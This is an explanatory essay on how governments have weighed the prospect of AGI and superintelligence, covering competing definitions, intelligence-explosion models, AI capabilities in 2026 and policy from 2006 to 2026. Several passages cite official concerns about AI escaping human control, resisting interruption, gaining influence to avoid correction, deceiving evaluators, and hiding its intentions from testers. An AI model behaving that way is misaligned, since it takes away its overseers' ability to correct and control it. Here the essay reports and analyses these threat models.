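# Have governments faced up to the prospect of machines smarter than humans, and why is that future so hard to imagine?

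## What does "smarter than humans" mean, and how near is it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, notes in an overview of the term AGI that several AI companies have said they intend to build it. Governments have to decide how far to prepare for AGI and for what might follow it, although nobody has settled where the threshold lies. The terms became more confusing in September 2026, when the US executive branch adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all AI, regardless of how capable it is.

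### Rival definitions of AGI

The term AGI first appeared in 1997, in an article by Mark Gubrud about military technologies, according to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Definitions have multiplied since. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND Europe, sets a lower bar, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

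Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a scale rather than a single threshold. They rank a general system by comparing its performance on most non-physical tasks with that of adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional AGI" reaches the 99th. The highest level is a system that outperforms every human, which they call artificial superintelligence.

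Suppose a system did most desk work slightly better than the median professional, outperforming six in ten accountants at accounting and six in ten translators at translation. It can learn new tasks, but somebody has to check its work every hour. On the DeepMind scale, this is a Competent AGI. It also meets Negele and colleagues' definition if "humans" means typical workers, because matching them is enough. It is probably not AGI under OpenAI's Charter, since a system that needs hourly checks is hardly "highly autonomous", and Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's threshold is closest to their Exceptional level. The Charter's "economically valuable work" could also include physical jobs such as plumbing and surgery, which the word "cognitive" excludes from RAND Europe's definition.

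Much also depends on which humans we compare the machine with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer DeepMind framework, divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system on each faculty against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, an easier comparison than skilled practitioners. A system might beat nearly everyone at reasoning but fall below the median at learning. They would report the whole profile, and they warn that a serious weakness in even one faculty probably means failure at some tasks most people can manage.

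The disagreement already has practical consequences. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, co-founder Greg Brockman said that one could now speak of AGI, but called the concept grey, blurred and even "spiritual". Ballerano (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, contrasts those remarks with the more exact wording of OpenAI's Charter, and points out that AGI has also had a contractual and financial meaning in the company's agreements with Microsoft. If a law took effect "when AGI arrives", whoever chose the definition would determine when the law started to apply.

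### The intelligence explosion

AGI and superintelligence could arrive decades apart. The best-known argument that they would not comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing's wartime code-breakers. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in a book excerpt on Bookmate).

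Good's argument assumes that somebody has built a machine that surpasses people at everything, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Such a machine would by definition be better than people at designing machines, but that alone wouldn't cause an explosion. Better machines must also be physically possible, and the gains must outpace the growing difficulty of finding them. Suppose each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last, but each new machine is only 50% better at finding improvements. Each step then takes a third longer than the one before, so machines keep improving without an explosion.

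Chan, Winter and colleagues take up this difficulty in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They start with a more modest machine than Good's, one that need only be skilled at AI research and development. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost at once, while new chips take years.

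The process begins when AI systems can do the research at expert level and cost about as much to run as they do today. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power would provide about 20 million researcher-days of work per day. Allowing for error, Chan and colleagues put the figure between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

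That workforce must then improve AI faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues model the growth of A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software has the same effect as adding researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and its path depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is below 1, growth slows; if r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant; and if r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last.

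Historical data on three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

It would arguably be wrong to read these neat figures as forecasts, and Chan and colleagues do not present them that way.

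Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them as low as 0.38, so the data are also compatible with progress that peters out. Computing power grew throughout the period, and some of the gains attributed to software may have come from that growth, in which case the true r is lower. Accounting for other omissions, such as improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, would raise the estimates.

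For an explosion to happen, nothing else can slow the loop either. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need ever more computing power as the largest models grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues have no direct measurements of which ones or how much they would matter. Outside mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly, progress may also have to wait for slow data from the physical world. Chan and colleagues conclude that the pathway is coherent and consistent with the evidence so far. That is a much weaker claim than Good's "unquestionably", but they think it is enough to make preparation urgent.

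### Where AI stands in December 2026

The usual measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, reports that the horizon for software work rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. By November it had reached about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The title of the METR update that gave this figure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". In September the best models were already passing nearly all of METR's long tasks.

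In mathematics the change has been abrupt. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI had already resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September, then released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times,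 in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), that he had never expected to see even a weaker version of the Riemann result in his lifetime.

AI also does a growing share of the work of making AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October, twice the rate in March. Some of that rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers gave them. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in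 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's part in the research.

People still provide most of the direction in AI research. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. The agents have a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the software that serves models to users.

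AI models show similar gaps in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard on judgment-heavy work either. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that benchmark time horizons badly overstate what the systems can do in messy real projects.

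How close AI is to being smarter than humans depends heavily on the definition. AI has surpassed the best humans in parts of mathematics. Evidence from offices and laboratories suggests that it still falls short of the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work". The DeepMind scale cannot yet settle the question, since Burnell and colleagues judged in March 2026 that existing benchmarks were not good enough to place a system on it reliably. Writing before any of the mathematical results of 2026, Negele and colleagues thought AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

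### Five levels of engagement

A government can respond to this prospect at five levels of seriousness. The examples here come from an invented country, Marovia.

| Level | What the government does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Says publicly that AGI or superintelligence may come | Marovia's prime minister tells parliament that machines may one day outthink people |
| Assess | Studies how likely it is and what it would do | The finance ministry publishes an estimate of tax revenue if AI takes over half of office work |
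| Plan | Settles in advance who will do what | The cabinet adopts a written procedure for an AI system that its developer can no longer stop |
| Equip | Gives institutions the staff, money, access and powers to act | Parliament funds a testing institute and gives it a legal right to examine unreleased models |
| Decide | Takes a decision that binds someone | The regulator orders a company to suspend a training run, and the company must comply |

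Governments do not always take these steps in order. Marovia could decide to ban a kind of training run after a frightening incident without ever having assessed the subject.

A speech that mentions superintelligence is weak evidence that a government has done more than acknowledge the issue. It is easy to give, it doesn't bind the speaker's successors, and the same minister can give investors a reassuring version the following week. Funding and legal powers are stronger evidence. Funding takes money from some other purpose, and an auditor can later check where it went. A legal power has to be drafted and voted through, and officials who never heard the speech can still use it. Because spending can be checked, outsiders can also compare budgets in a way they can't compare speeches. RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* compares the EU AI Office's €46 million in funding with the £100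 million of Britain's AI Security Institute as one sign that Europe is underprepared.

Judging a government by its budgets and powers also requires checking what the money buys and whether anyone has ever used the powers. An AI office may spend its whole budget on consumer complaints, and a regulator may hold a power for years without the staff to use it. A government may also keep its plans for an AI emergency classified, so an outsider who finds no plan cannot be sure that none exists.

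## When did governments first consider the prospect, and what did they conclude?

By early 2017, more than five years before the release of ChatGPT, official bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union had all written about machines surpassing humans. The common complaint that governments ignored the subject is therefore false as stated, though partly justified. Several bodies considered the prospect and gave reasons for leaving it until later. From 2021, governments began to accept that AGI might come, but they did not work out what they would do about it. Silence about AGI is harder to interpret, because some official texts never mention it even though people in the same government expected it.

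### Robot rights in 2006

In December 2006 the British government's Horizon Scanning Centre released about 250 short papers on developments that might matter over the next 50 years. One of them asked whether intelligent robots might someday claim rights. According to The Register (2006), the management consultancy Outsights and the pollster Ipsos MORI wrote the paper. They reasoned that a state that gave robots full rights would owe them income support, housing and possibly "robo-healthcare".

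The consultants came closest to the idea of superintelligence when they wrote that a "monumental shift" could occur if robots could reproduce, improve or think for themselves, a remark highlighted in Londonist's *I Robot* (2006). I. J. Good's 1965 argument also rests on machines that improve themselves, but the consultants' paper ran to little more than 700 words, which left no room to develop the idea.

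Accounts differ on how likely the consultants thought any of this was. The roboticist Winfield (2007), in *The Rights of Robot*, says that they rated the likelihood at one star out of three and put the timescale at 21 to more than 50 years. According to a USA Today story reposted by Slice of SciFi (2006), they gave no view on likelihood. Winfield thought the chance of robots gaining human rights within 50 years was negligible, because robots at the time were roughly as intelligent as insects.

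The government's chief scientific adviser, Sir David King, said that officials were not trying to predict the future but needed to explore the broadest range of possibilities, as quoted in Azara Blog's *More pointless "research" looking into the future* (2006). The consultants gave the same warning to the radio reporter Beard (2006), in *Robots have rights too*. King wanted the papers to stimulate debate, but they were only a weak acknowledgement of the prospect, because they came from contractors rather than ministers and nobody in government had to act on them.

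### The White House report of 2016

A much fuller assessment followed ten years later, in October 2016, when the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report was written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The committee described an intelligence explosion and a "dystopian" version of it in which machines escape human control and people might even go extinct, but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, reprinted these passages in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

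The committee gave two reasons. It agreed with private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away, because many years of work on narrow systems had brought general ones little closer. It also argued that, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It thought dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems was the best way to build the capacity to handle more extreme ones later, provided the government also invested in research on longer-term capabilities.

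It is doubtful that the right policies are the same either way, even over ten or fifteen years. A treaty allowing countries to inspect each other's AI laboratories, for example, might take a decade to negotiate. A government that feared losing control of AI would have good reason to start at once, while one that worried only about biased hiring software would have no reason to start. The argument that officials need not settle a question nobody can answer therefore works only if AGI is far enough away to leave time for slow preparations.

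The committee's evidence on timing was less reassuring than its conclusion. It cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040, then 24 years away. According to Slator, a news site for the translation industry, the report also put the possible arrival of AGI anywhere from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future.

The committee made some provision for being wrong. Researchers at the White House's workshops had suggested signs that AGI might be approaching, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person, or a single method that could do the work of AI's many separate techniques. Another was progress in transfer learning, where a system applies what it has learned to new kinds of problem. The Future of Life Institute reported that a new subcommittee would monitor such milestones. In an interview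 with Wired, President Obama similarly saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks. He expected that if AGI took three to five decades, later generations would see it coming and deal with it.

Large language models have since arguably met the last two of those tests, at least in part. One general method now produces text, computer code and mathematical proofs, and models routinely apply what they have learned to tasks nobody trained them on. When discussing milestones, the committee did not say what the government should do when one was reached.

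Most of the advice the White House received in 2016 favoured waiting. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who opened the workshops, argued that there was plenty of time to address AGI later. In response to a public request for comments, Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that most researchers were sceptical of superintelligent AI. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought it was decades away and perhaps impossible. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and school debating clubs.

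Some of the dissent came from industry. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Andrew Critch of MIRI warned that a powerful system might find clever ways around the constraints people placed on it, so developers could not rely on building it first and seeing what happened. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four topics for immediate research, including how to stop a system from resisting interruption.

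MIRI nevertheless called the report "very promising", because the government had acknowledged the debate and backed long-term research. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) criticized the report for repeating a comparison between AI's promise and advances in mobile computing. Hibbard thought AI should be compared with the first appearance of life on Earth. He suspected that officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public. The simpler explanation is that they believed the experts they had consulted. Either way, the Obama administration had assessed the prospect, given its reasons and set the matter aside.

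### Two verdicts in early 2017

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, was more dismissive. The Pentagon had asked it about AGI because existing robots coped badly with open, unpredictable settings, and officials thought the military would need machines with more general intelligence. When they asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for a machine to acquire knowledge in a general way, JASON answered "Generally speaking, no" in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It wrote that most computer scientists regarded claims of existential threats from AI as "at best uninformed", and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI research "modest".

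JASON based this view on how AI was then advancing. Its recent successes came from deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, and each success was confined to a particular domain. JASON thought these technologies might have only a modest effect on AGI, which it treated as a small and separate field. This was its main mistake, because the general-purpose models of the 2020s came out of deep learning itself. JASON was more perceptive about reliability, warning that deep networks fail in ways people have little intuition for and that engineers still lacked mature methods for checking that a system would do what they wanted.

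The European Parliament took up the subject in a resolution in February 2017, the same year China published its national AI plan. The *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) had been far more alarming than the final resolution. In it, Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of the file, warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She wrote that if nobody prepared for this, people might lose the ability to control their own creation and even to ensure the survival of the species.

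By January 2017 the legal affairs committee had removed nearly all of this. In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), only one clause remained, which mentioned a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Parliament adopted the same clause in the final resolution, by 451 votes to 138 according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

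The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) reduced the draft's warning but expanded some of its requests. The draft had asked for research programmes that could quickly verify the real risks of the technology. The final text asked instead for research into possible long-term risks, and called it essential to guarantee "that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". But where Delvaux had called for the creation of a European agency for robotics and AI, the final text only asked the European Commission to consider one.

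The resolution was not binding, because Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law but cannot propose one itself. Most of it concerned nearer-term problems, such as who should pay when a robot injures somebody. On the five-level scale, Parliament acknowledged the prospect and asked others to assess it. The Commission did not set up an AI Office until 2024.

### Britain takes AGI "seriously"

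Near the end of its 2021 *National AI Strategy*, the UK Government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring to Britain and the world. A non-aligned system is one whose goals conflict with what people want. Five years earlier, the White House committee had treated superintelligence as a speculative worry.

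The commitments that followed were thin by comparison. The British government's Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, starting with basic questions such as how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would also monitor AI progress more precisely, and central government would work with the security services to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue. The strategy contained no procedure for handling a non-aligned system, and the passage set no deadline for the assessment.

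The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report, several hundred pages long, in the same year. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work wrote that Americans "have not yet grappled" with how profoundly AI would affect them. But *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, NSCAI's overview of the technology, lists "more general" AI as one of several frontiers of research, and the commission stressed how different existing systems were from people. It did note that five years earlier, few experts would have predicted machines that could write almost like humans.

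### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

ChatGPT's success moved the subject from strategy documents to meetings of world leaders. Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres (2023) told the members that he had been "shocked and impressed" by generative AI. The council also heard from two outside briefers, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (UN Security Council, 2023).

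The starkest warning came from Zeng, an invited scientist rather than a representative of a member state. Glenn (2023) reports in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* that Zeng said the world needed both near-term and long-term strategies to prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction. Clark urged governments not to leave the technology to private companies alone. According to Glenn, essentially every country favoured some kind of international system. The meeting put human extinction on the Council's record, but the Council adopted no resolution.

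In October 2023 the British government published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, that analysed how people might lose control of AI. They might hand over important decisions until they could no longer easily take them back, or a system might work to gain influence and avoid correction. Officials reported that experts disagreed sharply about how likely this was. In a speech the day after the paper came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak named superintelligence as an extreme and unlikely risk and told the public not to lose sleep over it.

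On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberately or by accident, and gave problems of control as one reason. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again. The declaration does not use the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", which probably made it easier for so many governments to sign.

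The declaration was not binding, and the more lasting result was the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States each announced around the time of the summit. The British institute had substantial funding and staff, and it began testing models from the leading companies, although they gave it access voluntarily. It was an early case of a government equipping itself to examine frontier AI, only two years after the strategy in which Britain had promised to assess the long-term risk.

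The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. The law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble lists problems of control among them. Those duties did not apply until August 2025.

### A call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, concluded instead that the US should race to acquire AGI. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to do this. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Washington Times (2024) described the new program's aim as surpassing anything that China had created.

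The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains", but added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to describing superintelligence. An instruction to build such systems before China does should specify which of the two is the goal, because AGI and superintelligence would differ greatly in how hard they are to control.

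Critics doubted that there was a race to win. A freelance journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter argued that the commission was recommending a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The commission emphasised partnerships between government and companies, but set out no specific investment strategy. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reports that the proposal came when both parties in Washington wanted to outcompete China and few people in power wanted to regulate AI.

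The proposal is hard to place on the five-level scale because building AGI first is not the same as preparing for it. The commission took AGI more seriously than JASON had, and wanted Congress to spend heavily on it. But the Manhattan Project produced a bomb, and governments then spent decades working out how to live with such weapons. As of January 2025, Congress had not created an AGI programme.

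### What the Biden White House believed

Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, gave his account in March 2025, after leaving office. He was one of several people who had approached the journalist Ezra Klein to say that AGI was close and the country was not ready, according to the programme description for New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade.

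Some of this thinking went back to the start of the administration. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2025), Buchanan recalled arriving in 2021 believing that AI would matter greatly to national security and that computing power would drive its progress. He could not prove either idea at the time, but by 2025 he felt that events had confirmed both.

In Klein's interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. is Coming* (2025), Buchanan said that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after its time in office. He thought export controls on advanced chips were good policy under almost any circumstances and gained time, while the AI Safety Institute would give whichever team came next the means to manage the technology. Klein complained that nobody could say what should follow. Buchanan replied that it was reasonable to expect AGI soon "without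 having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, because officials ought to understand what they are doing before they act.

Buchanan took much the same approach as the White House report of 2016. He preferred measures that made sense whatever happened, and left the harder choices to people who would know more. Officials in 2016 thought those people would have decades, but Buchanan thought AI was moving so fast that they would have only a few years, and if he was right, the same caution was much riskier.

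Buchanan is a former official explaining his own record, and his timeline is open to dispute. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter enormously but thought Klein was far too certain it was imminent. One adviser's belief was also not the declared position of the US government. President Biden's main executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, does not use the term AGI, but it defines the models that most concerned the White House partly by the danger that they might evade human control through deception.

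The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, so Klein was not quite right when he suggested in the interview that everything the administration had asked of companies was voluntary. With the institute and this requirement, the Biden administration got as far as equipping itself and making a limited binding decision, but by Buchanan's own account it had no detailed plan for AGI. Congress had written neither the institute nor the reporting requirement into law, so the next president could drop both.

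## What has the United States government done since 2025?

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, so developers no longer had to report their safety tests to the government. His administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it. For more than a year, it treated AI mainly as a race against China that the United States could lose by regulating too much. In 2026, more dangerous models and public alarm pushed the administration to take further steps, but nearly all of them were voluntary for companies. Congress gave the most direct order to prepare for AGI, which covers only the Pentagon.

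### The administration's position in 2025

Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's view at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by hand-wringing. He did not discuss AGI. He assured his audience that AI would never replace human beings, although several of the companies he was defending had said they intended to build systems that could do most human work.

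The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations for speeding up innovation, building data centres and spreading American technology abroad. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summed the plan up as a call to remove "onerous regulations". Like Vance's speech, the plan does not discuss AGI or superintelligence. It does recommend research into controlling AI systems, on the grounds that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It also recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks.

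Those measures would be useful if AGI arrived, but the Action Plan contains no view on whether AGI is near, distant or impossible. The White House committee of 2016 had at least explained why it thought AGI could wait. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, did write in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong.

The same priorities lasted into the winter. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It opens by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the military. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks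 of imperfect alignment". He was accepting some of the risk from non-aligned systems, which Britain had promised in 2021 to take seriously.

### Congress orders the Pentagon to study AGI

Three weeks before Hegseth's memo, Congress had given his department a different instruction. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence policy law, required the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The act became law on 18 December 2025. The section's full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under the title *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

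The committee's members are very senior. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. It also includes the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office.

They must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and for reducing its risks. They must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain, and find out whether adversaries are pursuing it and how to defend against them. They also have to write a strategy for keeping people in charge that covers how commanders would oversee an advanced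 system and how humans could override it.

Congress did not define AGI for the committee, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds human abilities "across any task". That is a far higher bar than being able to do most economically useful work. From the same forecasts, the committee could conclude that AGI is a long way off if it adopted IBM's definition, or close if it used RAND Europe's.

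The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee must meet at least every three months until it is dissolved at the end of 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues found that, by 30 June 2026, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that its members had met. This does not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because Congress did not require it to announce either event. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked Hegseth to have officials brief Senate staff on the plans within 60 days.

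There are good reasons to expect little from the committee. Congress gave it no staff or budget, and it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues think its members might hand the work to subordinates, who could draft something that satisfies Congress but puts off the harder disagreements. They also see some promise, since Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for leaders' attention and similar committees have helped with software and autonomous systems. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (April 2026), describes the committee in a single sentence that does not mention AGI.

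### The June 2026 order

The White House changed course because of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model could find security flaws in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. According to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models in front of technology executives on 21 May, but cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

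President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June without a ceremony. An earlier draft asked companies to give the government 90 days' access to a model before its release, as reported in Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order allows up to 30 days.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted organisations that receive the model next. These steps are voluntary for developers, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing system.

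Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could use the NSA director's wide discretion against companies they were quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

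The order does not mention AGI or loss of control. Its threshold depends entirely on hacking ability, so a model mediocre at hacking but skilled at hiding its intentions from testers could fall below it. Even so, the order gave security agencies a standing way to examine some unreleased models, which they could later extend to other dangers.

### Artificial intelligence becomes "Super Intelligence"

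By September public concern had moved beyond hacking. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that AI was improving in ways they did not fully understand, communities were protesting against data centres, and people were worried about their jobs. Trump responded by looking for a new name for AI. He ran several polls on his social network, and "superior intelligence" won at least one, according to *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would use the term "super intelligence", and that he would encourage the technology and "not rein it in".

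A week later he made the change official with an executive order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Executive agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law permits. They do not have to alter old regulations and contracts, and the order cannot change the wording of statutes.

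Trump defended the new name by arguing that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes White House officials as saying that the old term implies a mere imitation of human intelligence, and that today's systems do much more. They have a point, since the old name dates from the 1950s and describes modern systems poorly. According to Hindustan Times, the motive was more political, to improve the image of an unpopular technology.

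The order defines its new term, Super Intelligence, as everything that existing law calls artificial intelligence. As quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so it includes a program that suggests films.

Before September 2026, an official could say that superintelligence did not exist yet and that the government should prepare for it. In the new official vocabulary, superintelligence already exists, so it is confusing to talk about preparing for it. If a senator asked next year whether the government had a plan for superintelligence, an official could truthfully answer that the Pentagon has a Super Intelligence Office, the Justice Department has a Super Intelligence Task Force, and citizens can look up government services through a Super Intelligence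 portal called America.gov. The official would still not have explained what the government would do about a machine that outthinks people.

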